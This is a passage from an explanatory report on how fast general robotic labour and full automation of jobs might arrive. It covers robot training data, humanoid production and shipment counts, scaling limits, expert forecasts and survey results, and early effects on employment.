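Fast forecasters can reply that many robots can collect data at once. A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. Ten thousand robots running nonstop would record that much in ten years, and a million robots working 2,000 hours a year would do it in just over five months. Even teleoperation looks affordable by the standards of the AI industry. If operators cost $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion, roughly a fortieth of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. (The robots would cost extra.)

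Much depends on how quickly data collection grows. Suppose the world records one year of robot data in the first year:

| Growth in the amount recorded each year | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years |
| Doubles every year | 17 years |
| Triples every year | 11 years |
| Grows tenfold every year | 6 years |

Goldberg's headline number assumes no growth, which he does not expect. The growth rate affects the date far more than the exact target does, as in Cotra's forecast based on brain size.

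It is also unclear how much data robots need. Nobody has shown that a robot needs as many hours of movement as a language model needs of reading. A vision-language-action model has already learned from web data what a plate looks like and where plates usually go, so robot data only has to supply the rest. π0.5 worked in new homes after training on 400 hours of data from its own type of robot and much more from other robots. But tidying is a small part of physical work. Language models have well-studied scaling laws that let developers estimate how much a model will improve with more data. To predict when robots will be able to do general work, forecasters need an equally reliable law for physical skills across many jobs.

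Counting hours also ignores variety. A million robots moving the same boxes would reach 876 million hours without collecting any data in a bathroom. Ai and colleagues tested the effect of variety by removing the most varied fifth of their robot data. The model became much worse at short new tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less harm. Data quality also matters, as the laundry experiment showed. If the robots have no touch sensors, recording for longer won't add touch data.

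The hardest condition to meet may be that a million robots must be worth running before they have learned to do everything. Employers won't pay for a machine that fails at a third of its jobs, so it never collects the data needed to improve it. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow work and combining learning with traditional engineering, or "good old-fashioned engineering" as he calls it, in which separate modules handle tasks such as planning a collision-free path. The company then uses data from the working robots to improve them and teach them related tasks.

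Goldberg gives two examples, Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel sorters of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's machines collected their 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels, or about 520 parcels per hour of data. They drop a few parcels an hour, a failure rate below 1%, and people nearby deal with those. The sorters were worth paying for at that failure rate because each mistake did little harm and the task hardly changed. In a home or a hospital, mistakes do more harm and the tasks change constantly, so robots there would probably have to be more reliable before anyone paid to use them while they were still learning.

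## Robots in use, robot production and forecasts of robotic labour

Robots that learn while doing paid jobs could supply much of the missing data on physical work, but few of the humanoids shipped in 2026 work in factories or warehouses. The robots that do paid work in large numbers don't look like people. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that in 2025 manufacturers made 570,000 robotic arms, largely for electronics and car factories, and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. They also made 81,000 four-legged robots, for jobs such as inspection and security, and about 16,000 humanoids.

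### How many humanoids, and what they do

Published counts of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two:

| Who counted | Robots shipped | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| China's Committee of 100 for humanoid robotics | Over 40,000 | China |

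The first count comes from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), the second from The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), the third from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the last from Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The two higher counts come from Chinese industry bodies, which have a reason to make the industry look large.

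Counts of humanoid robots also depend on the definition. Agibot, the largest maker, sells some robots with a human-like torso on wheels, which its rival Unitree says are not humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Counterpoint credits Agibot with about 9,700 robots in the half-year and Unitree with just over 7,000.

China almost certainly dominates humanoid robot production. Smart Analytics Global and the Committee of 100 both put its share at 97%, although their totals differ widely. *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026) cites the consultancy Omdia's worldwide total of about 13,000 humanoid robots for 2025. The American companies Figure, Agility and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 of these.

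Counterpoint also estimated how the robots of early 2026 are used: 33.6% for entertainment, 27% for research and producing training data, 19% for guiding visitors in public places, 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received under 18%, or roughly 3,900 robots.

Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict this by reporting that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. But Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guiding, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70.3%, so the two firms may well agree about how the robots are used and differ only on whether entertainment counts as a commercial use.

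Even the robots in factories are often still being tested. The Committee of 100 describes "routine deployment", but Liao (2026) writes in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that manufacturers are putting robots to work on trial lines. Shipment counts also don't show how many hours the robots work, how fast they are, or how often a person has to step in.

### Price and reliability

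Humanoid robots are already cheap to buy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts the price of Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500 and reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Robot prices can also fall a long way, as Chinese makers of four-legged robots have shown by undercutting the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90%.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a person who costs $30 an hour. This holds only if the robot works at human speed and without supervision. A robot that works 12 hours a day at half a person's speed does $180 worth of work a day. If one attendant paid $30 an hour looks after four such robots, supervision costs $90 a day per robot. Each robot then takes 11 months to pay for itself, and the buyer loses money if it breaks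 down for good before then.

Present humanoids are probably further from Binder's assumptions than that. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says their batteries last minutes rather than hours, they can't recharge themselves or get up after a fall, and they grip objects very slowly. He adds that remote operators control the robots when they handle objects in live demonstrations, and that the companies plan to use such operators in customers' homes.

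These claims cover a whole industry, and some models may do better. Brooks also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he is not a neutral judge. But he quotes people who make humanoids saying much the same, including Agility's chief technology officer, who said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

Simpler machines have proved reliable in industrial use. In late 2025, a factory in Oregon retired a Sawyer, an arm-and-torso robot from one of Brooks's earlier companies, after it had run for 35,236 hours, equivalent to four years of continuous operation.

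### Tesla's schedule

Elon Musk promised that Tesla would build thousands of Optimus robots by the end of 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Tesla* (2025). Omdia's range for that year suggests that Tesla shipped at most 500. The company may have kept others for its own use, but it also had trouble with early production.

In October 2025, Musk said that Tesla might start building the third version of Optimus in the first quarter of 2026. The company itself aimed for production by the end of 2026, as Carlson reported in *Tesla profit tumbles 31% despite record sales of EVs as costs rise*. Tesla met that target, announcing in October 2026 that its high-volume lines in Fremont, California, had begun production, but it gave no unit numbers or price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

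Tesla's first Optimus robots will go to an "Optimus Academy" to collect training data. Playtech.ro's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* (2026) says Tesla plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this and still has problems with the hands, mechanical wear and the AI. Musk said it would make no sense to sell a robot that breaks down after a few weeks. He expects to solve the main problems and deliver the first robots to customers around the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026).

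Musk also expects production to reach 20,000 a week in "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer". ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) presents this as a goal for the end of 2027. That rate would be just over a million robots a year, about 20 times what Counterpoint expects the whole industry to ship in 2026. cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reports that the Fremont line can in principle build a million a year, but that Tesla is still changing parts of the design.

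### Self-driving taxis as a precedent

Driverless taxis are the closest thing to a general robot that the public can hire, and their history suggests that wide use comes long after a good demonstration. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), which reports the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel.

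The panel's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of trips by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. Growing from 0.27% to 20% in six years means doubling about once a year, so the experts expect a slow start followed by very fast growth. Waymo's plan to expand from five major cities in 2025 to ten in 2026 roughly fits that pattern.

Waymo's robotaxi service still depends on people. Brooks describes remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, agents who answer passengers' calls, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a customer left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights, but many stopped and sent requests for human confirmation. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. In May 2026, Waymo stopped driving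 on freeways after several safety incidents.

Tesla has fallen further behind on its taxi promises than on its robot promises. Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla's taxi service could reach ten metropolitan areas by the end of that year. A year later, Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab carried passengers only in Austin, though the company also offered rides in ordinary Teslas in parts of Dallas and other areas.

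The comparison with self-driving cars could be too pessimistic about robots, because many of a robot's mistakes would be less dangerous than a car's. Learning methods are also much better than they were in 2009. But a self-driving taxi does one job on roads built for cars, while most physical work happens in places not designed for robots.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most of them give a year before which something will not happen. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well, but that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) graded several more in the middle of the year, some of them before they were due:

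| Prediction | Not before | Brooks's assessment in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, because Waymo can't grow fivefold in 2027 |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | 2028 | Correct, with no plausible demonstration yet |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Correct, with no solid demonstration of even one |
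| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2030 (expensive), 2035 (affordable) | Open, but probably too optimistic |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open |

Brooks's predictions have been far more accurate than the robot and car companies' own schedules. But a prediction that something will not happen before 2028 can be wrong only if it happens sooner, so someone who expected no progress at all would have scored just as well. Brooks also grades his own predictions and decides what counts. He gives Waymo only partial credit because it uses remote staff, although passengers may not care. His record is a good reason to discount promises for the next two or three years, but it is much weaker evidence about whether general robotic labour will arrive in 2035 or 2060.

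He also did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. Launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he calls very high for any complex technology.

### From 50,000 robots to 90 million

The car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year, which is a useful yardstick for robots that are to do a large share of physical work. Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments of just over 50,000 in 2026. Getting from there to 90 million takes

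log₂(90,000,000 / 50,000) ≈ 10.8 doublings.

The table shows the first year output would pass 90 million, for three starting points and three growth rates. The last starting point assumes that the Committee of 100's count is right and that the second half of 2026 is somewhat better than the first.

| Starting point | 38% a year | Doubling every year | Fourfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 2025 | 2053 | 2038 | 2032 |
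| 50,000 in 2026 | 2050 | 2037 | 2032 |
| 100,000 in 2026 | 2048 | 2036 | 2031 |

The dispute over 2026 shipments has little effect on the forecast date. Doubling the figure brings the date forward by only one or two years, while the choice of growth rate moves it by almost two decades.

Production of humanoid robots is growing roughly fourfold a year. Denain and Rivière found that it doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, and Smart Analytics Global's figures show 3.7-fold growth in the year to mid-2026. They don't expect this to last, because it is easy to multiply a few thousand robots and because most buyers want them for research or publicity. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million shipments in 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year from the 60,000 it forecasts for 2026.

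### Gears and factories

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. Wartime production offers some precedents. American tank output grew 2.6-fold a year before demand surged in the Second World War and 4.5-fold a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to growing 4.7-fold a year, but the United States still took four years to build the industry. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2.

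Most robot parts would not hold production back. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The tightest limit is on precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's design, six are of a type called planetary, and the world makes about three million of those a year, so

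3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

is the most that present supply allows, even if no other industry bought any. Tesla's target of a million a year is twice that. Tesla is developing some of its own gears, which may help, but its robot's hands have about 50 actuators each. If other makers adopted hands that complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow fourfold by 2030 under current plans and 10- to 30-fold under extreme demand.

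A Chinese company can build a new factory in six to nine months if it hurries. Western companies usually need two years or more, though they can convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's largest, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The car industry employs far more people than that, so labour is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

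Denain and Rivière think that if the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. These estimates assume that human engineers and managers run everything and that robots do not help build robots.

### An economy that builds its own workers

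Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, does not make that assumption. He argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate machines, since remote jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. People have used remote manipulators for decades to handle radioactive material and build underwater structures, so in his view the hardware has long been good enough and only an AI to control it was missing.

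Once robots can do the work, an economy can manufacture its own workforce. A version with a single product shows why this matters. Let a be the share of output that production uses up, including worn-out equipment, b the value of the factories and machines needed for each dollar of yearly output, and s the share of the remaining output that goes into new capacity. The growth rate is then

g = s × (1 − a) / b

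With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, an economy that reinvests only 5% of its surplus grows by under 4% a year, while one that reinvests everything grows at a continuous rate of 71% a year and doubles in just under a year. People today consume most of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Robot workers could staff those factories, so building them would be profitable.

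Binder does the full calculation with US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Mining is about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would slow growth very little. Oil would run short, and replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

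In an interview with the research group Forethought, Binder adds that competition would make it hard for countries to hold back. Better robot designs from advanced AI would speed things up further, but his estimate doesn't rely on them.

Annual doubling is a rate for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects the world to take several years to double its total output after AGI arrives, and about four years to double its electricity. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. This is only a few times higher than Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and his forecast includes help from AI, which theirs leaves out.

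His tables are less suited to testing the early years, because each industry in them covers many products, so a shortage of one part, such as planetary reducers, would not show up. He also dismisses too quickly the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people must still do one task in 20, he says, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because everyone else can move to that task. This holds only if they can learn it. If the remaining task is repairing robot hands, millions of former drivers and cashiers will not help much at first.

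The argument depends most on its first step, from remote work to physical work, which Brooks would reject because robots lack touch. Binder replies that amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch. This is a good point about what simple grippers can do, though amputees can still feel forces through the arm and shoulder. Factories could also redesign their processes so that machines need less dexterity, but hospital robots would still need it to handle patients.

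### AGI soon, robots later

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*), up from 45% in October 2025. Unitree's G1 already sells for less than that, and a robot could meet the other criteria and still be bad at most household chores.

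The other question, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), had an estimate of 3.47 million robots sold for domestic tasks before 2031, based on answers from only 23 people. Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies about 1.1 million humanoids for all purposes from 2026 to 2030, so the Metaculus figure looks high unless robots improve suddenly. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, which would require about 13 million robots.

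The capability for general robotic labour could arrive with the first thousand robots that can do nearly any job, but replacing workers would take many more. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Rivière points out that "if you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots." At one robot per job, building them would take the world more than two years, even at three million a year.

Suppose that AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and can control robots well from the first day. Suppose also that robot production reaches ten million a year by the end of 2030, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and doubles every year after that. If each robot does the work of two people, there would be enough robots to replace a billion manual workers in 2035. If production grew at Falcon 9's 38% a year instead, it would take until 2039. Someone who expects AGI within two years can therefore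 still expect people to do most physical work for another decade, even without doubting that robots will be dexterous enough.

Those who share Brooks's doubts would add many years before the first step. He also argues in an August 2026 essay that electricity in homes, container shipping and other such technologies each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy (Brooks). Binder thinks such delays matter much less for machines that can be put to work like new employees. He calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050.

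## From capable machines to the automation of all jobs

People might keep many of their jobs for years even if machines could do every task and factories had built enough robots. Even full automation of labour (FAOL), which AI researchers expect decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), refers only to what machines could do. Whether employers replace people also depends on prices, laws, customers and how firms organise their work.

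Software that can do a bookkeeper's work is no use to a firm if running it costs more than the bookkeeper. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL exclude this case by requiring machines to be cheaper than people, but OpenAI's definition of AGI has no such requirement.

A country could also require a licensed doctor to approve every prescription, even after software makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. Liability has a similar effect. If a bridge collapses, courts and insurers know how to deal with the engineer who approved the design. Until they know how to deal with an AI that approved a design, a cautious firm has a reason to keep the engineer.

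Some customers will pay extra for a human teacher, carer or musician. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports an Anthropic survey in which about 75% of Americans rated AI at least as good as people at research, yet most did not want it in their own work. Workers' preferences are a poor guide to what employers and customers will choose, because employers and customers save money when a machine does the work, while the worker may lose a wage.

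Firms also have to reorganise before they gain much from AI. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said in a conversation at Harvard that large companies keep their data behind internal barriers, and that AI achieves little there until somebody reorganises the data and supplies the context (reported by 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*). Companies therefore pay for experiments before they see the benefits.

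### One task that holds up the rest

Suppose a building inspector spends four hours on each inspection, one at the site and three in the office checking plans and writing the report. In a 40-hour week the inspector completes ten. If AI takes over the office work at almost no cost, the inspector can complete 40. Better office AI can't raise that number further, because somebody still has to spend an hour at each site.

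The effect on jobs depends on demand. If the price of an inspection follows the cost of labour, it falls to a quarter. Let ε measure how strongly demand responds, so that customers order 4^ε times as many inspections. Each one needs a quarter of the labour, so the number of inspectors changes by a factor of

4^ε / 4

| Response of demand (ε) | Inspections | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | Same number | A quarter as many |
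| 0.5 | 2 times as many | Half as many |
| 1 | 4 times as many | The same number |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | Twice as many |

Automating three-quarters of this job could therefore eliminate most of the inspectors or double their number. But if a cheap robot could also do the site visit, firms would need no inspectors in any row of the table. The last task matters far more for employment than the earlier ones, and the obstacle to automating it may not be technical. A law requiring a human inspector at the site would keep some inspectors employed, just as a robot's inability to climb stairs would.

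*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies. If AI doubled productivity in those sectors and did nothing for care, construction or hospitality, total output would rise by only 20%. The arithmetic is right, but fast forecasters reject the assumption that AI and robots will do little for the other 80%.

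### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Invention can go very fast without speeding up the changes in how people work.

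Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI is the electric motor, which brought factories little benefit for almost 40 years, until owners redesigned buildings and production lines around it. They expect people to be especially cautious about adopting AI where mistakes are dangerous, and cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They think many people's jobs will shift towards supervising AI.

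Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that neither growth nor job losses have followed. This is less puzzling if adoption takes as long as Narayanan and Kapoor say. Many fast forecasters had not expected much economic change by 2026 either.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is more sceptical, partly because he doubts that AI will soon be able to do complex work. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports his forecast that AI will change about 5% of jobs and add 1.5% to GDP over ten years. He calls the jobs figure "no more than a guesstimate".

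Ege Erdil also forecast a late date, mainly because he had doubts about what AI will be able to do. In a 2025 debate with Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, he expected economic growth to take 30 to 35 years to pass 5% a year, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Erdil argued that each time AI masters one kind of work, another obstacle appears. AI had needed a billionfold increase in computing power over ten years to master games, language and much of mathematics. If developers could manage only another thousandfold increase by 2030, he thought, that might be enough for one more major ability, which might not be the planning and common sense that ordinary jobs require.

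Erdil therefore expects most of the delay before machines can do every task, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of it afterwards. Someone who accepts both arguments should add the two delays. By 2026, however, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, according to Patel. Full automation would presumably push growth above 5%, so he now seems to expect growth that fast at least 15 years sooner than he did in 2025.

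### Workers who need no new factory

Those who expect faster adoption reply that electricity is the wrong comparison. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but an AI that can do everything a remote employee does could use the same software, read the same instructions and attend the same meetings. It could also do much of the reorganising, such as tidying the company's data. If established firms were slow to adopt AI, a new company staffed mostly by AI could undercut them. Binder's claim that a few years of diffusion hardly matter depends on this kind of reasoning.

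Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, is between the two camps. He told NPR that the technology will improve very quickly but enter the economy more slowly than people think (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026).

People have taken up AI quickly. According to Gallup polls cited in Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, the share of American workers who use AI at work every day rose from 4% in 2023 to 15% in May 2026. The odds of daily use doubled about every 17 months. At that pace, half of workers would use AI daily by early 2030 and nine in ten by 2034, which is much faster than electricity spread through factories. But handing a whole job to an AI is a much bigger step than using one every day.

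People's attention can become the bottleneck in automating work, as it did at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

This suggests that agents will have to become much more reliable before firms can add them as easily as they hire people. It doesn't refute the argument for fast adoption, which is about AI that can do a whole job unsupervised, like a colleague whose manager trusts them enough not to read everything they write.

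### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Respondents first gave probabilities to three descriptions of AI in 2030:

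- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical tasks, and outdoes all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers. Robots can help in any home or factory.

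An ability counts only if AI can match people's cost and reliability at it, whether or not anyone has put it to use. On average, economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. As in the LEAP survey, each figure is the chance that a scenario will be the closest match to what happens, not that it will come true in full.

Respondents then forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025.

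| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 2030 | 2030, if rapid | 2050 | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| US public | 59% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Part of the decline comes from population ageing rather than AI. With slow AI progress, economists expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, 4.2 points more than with rapid progress. That difference is about 11 million people out of 270 million adults, or roughly one in fifteen of the present labour force. Economists therefore expected that the great majority of people who would otherwise be in the labour force would still have jobs or be looking for them, even 20 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks.

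Their growth forecasts were similarly restrained. They expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s overall, and by 3.5% after rapid progress. The AI experts expected 5.3% after rapid progress, just above the threshold in Erdil and Barnett's debate.

The economists' most common reason was slow diffusion, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned limited supplies of energy and chips, and expected ageing, trade wars and lower immigration to cancel out some of the gains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, adds that some saw human labour as a bottleneck in certain sectors, and that several doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which none has ever done.

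Economists also expected people to change jobs rather than stop working. If AI progressed rapidly, they thought care and service work would grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, while business and analytical jobs would stay at about 20%.

That last forecast is hard to reconcile with the scenario. If AI could outdo every paralegal and clerk by 2030, at no greater cost than a person, the forecast could hold only if firms left it largely unused for 20 years or found a lot of new office work for people. The forecast for care work has a similar problem, because the scenario includes robots that can help in any home. AI would presumably also keep improving after 2030, so economists who pictured the same machines in 2050 would have underestimated the change.

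There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges, they found roughly a one-in-seven chance that rapid progress would push participation below 45% by 2050. In the long-run forecasts, experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast it would arrive, so much of the dispute about jobs would remain even if they agreed on a date for AGI.

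The sample has weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the economists came from the group the team had identified as well known. The respondents were also younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region changed the results little. They answered before most of the AI progress of 2026.

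### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In Anthropic's October 2026 study of expectations, more than half of the company's staff think AI could handle 80% or more of their present duties by 2030, while only 5% of US workers say this about their own jobs. Anthropic polled its own staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026) describes how the two polls differed. Morning Consult used an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers. The public could say "don't know", which 12–21% did depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. These differences could not plausibly produce a gap as large as the one between 5% and more than half.

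However, the two groups do different work. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that US workers more often have manual or service jobs, and that Anthropic's staff can often try unreleased models. A programmer and a roofer who agree about AI could still give very different answers about their own jobs.

A machine that can do 80% of the work also doesn't necessarily replace the worker, as the building inspector shows. Anthropic's staff seem to agree, at least in the short run. NDTV reports that 95% of them expect the company to employ more people within a year. But most of them expect US unemployment above 12% in 2030, while most US workers expect about 8% or less.

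People who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and this link is about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ mainly over what AI will be able to do. This need not contradict Karger and colleagues, because two groups can show the same average link while the people within each disagree widely.

Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, which gave median growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median was 2.4%. The samples and dates differ, but much of the gap between 2.4% and 5.4% probably comes from the model, which turns modest-sounding answers about work into higher growth than most of the public expects.

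### Changes at work so far

*Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026) reports that one in five American companies uses AI in at least one part of its business, rising to two in five in the information sector. A firm that uses AI for marketing emails counts the same in these figures as one that has automated a department.

Programmers can produce much more code without finishing much more work. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that Anthropic's engineers each add code to the company's systems about five times as often as they did six months earlier. Suppose writing code used to take a third of the time spent on a program, and testing, reviewing and deciding what to build took the rest. If only the writing became five times as fast, a team would finish about 36% more programs in the same time. Some of the extra code may also be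 less useful.

Young workers show the clearest sign of harm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap at 19%. But Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI, so something other than AI may explain part of the decline.

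The link to AI is more direct at Anthropic, where about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI, according to NDTV. It also reports that juniors' share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025. Juniors' share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but the company tripled in size within a year. If its technical departments grew as fast, they employ about twice as many juniors as before.

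The American labour market looks healthy overall. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and McCrory found "no relative deterioration" in the occupations where people most often use Claude to automate tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'*. He works for a company with an interest in reassuring the public, but his reading of the data is hard to reconcile with its chief executive's warnings of 10–20% unemployment. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 job cuts between January and October, about a fifth of those announced. But Tech Trenches points out that total announced cuts fell by 44% from the year before, and that a company can choose whichever reason sounds best.

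The lack of disruption in these figures is weak evidence for slow forecasts of full automation. Employment in the inspector's job could hold steady or even grow until a machine took over the site visit, and then collapse. The fall in junior hiring is also weak evidence for fast forecasts, since firms may have automated the easiest tasks first. It would be more useful to count the occupations AI can handle from start to finish. McCrory's count, which covers only the use of Claude, is still zero.
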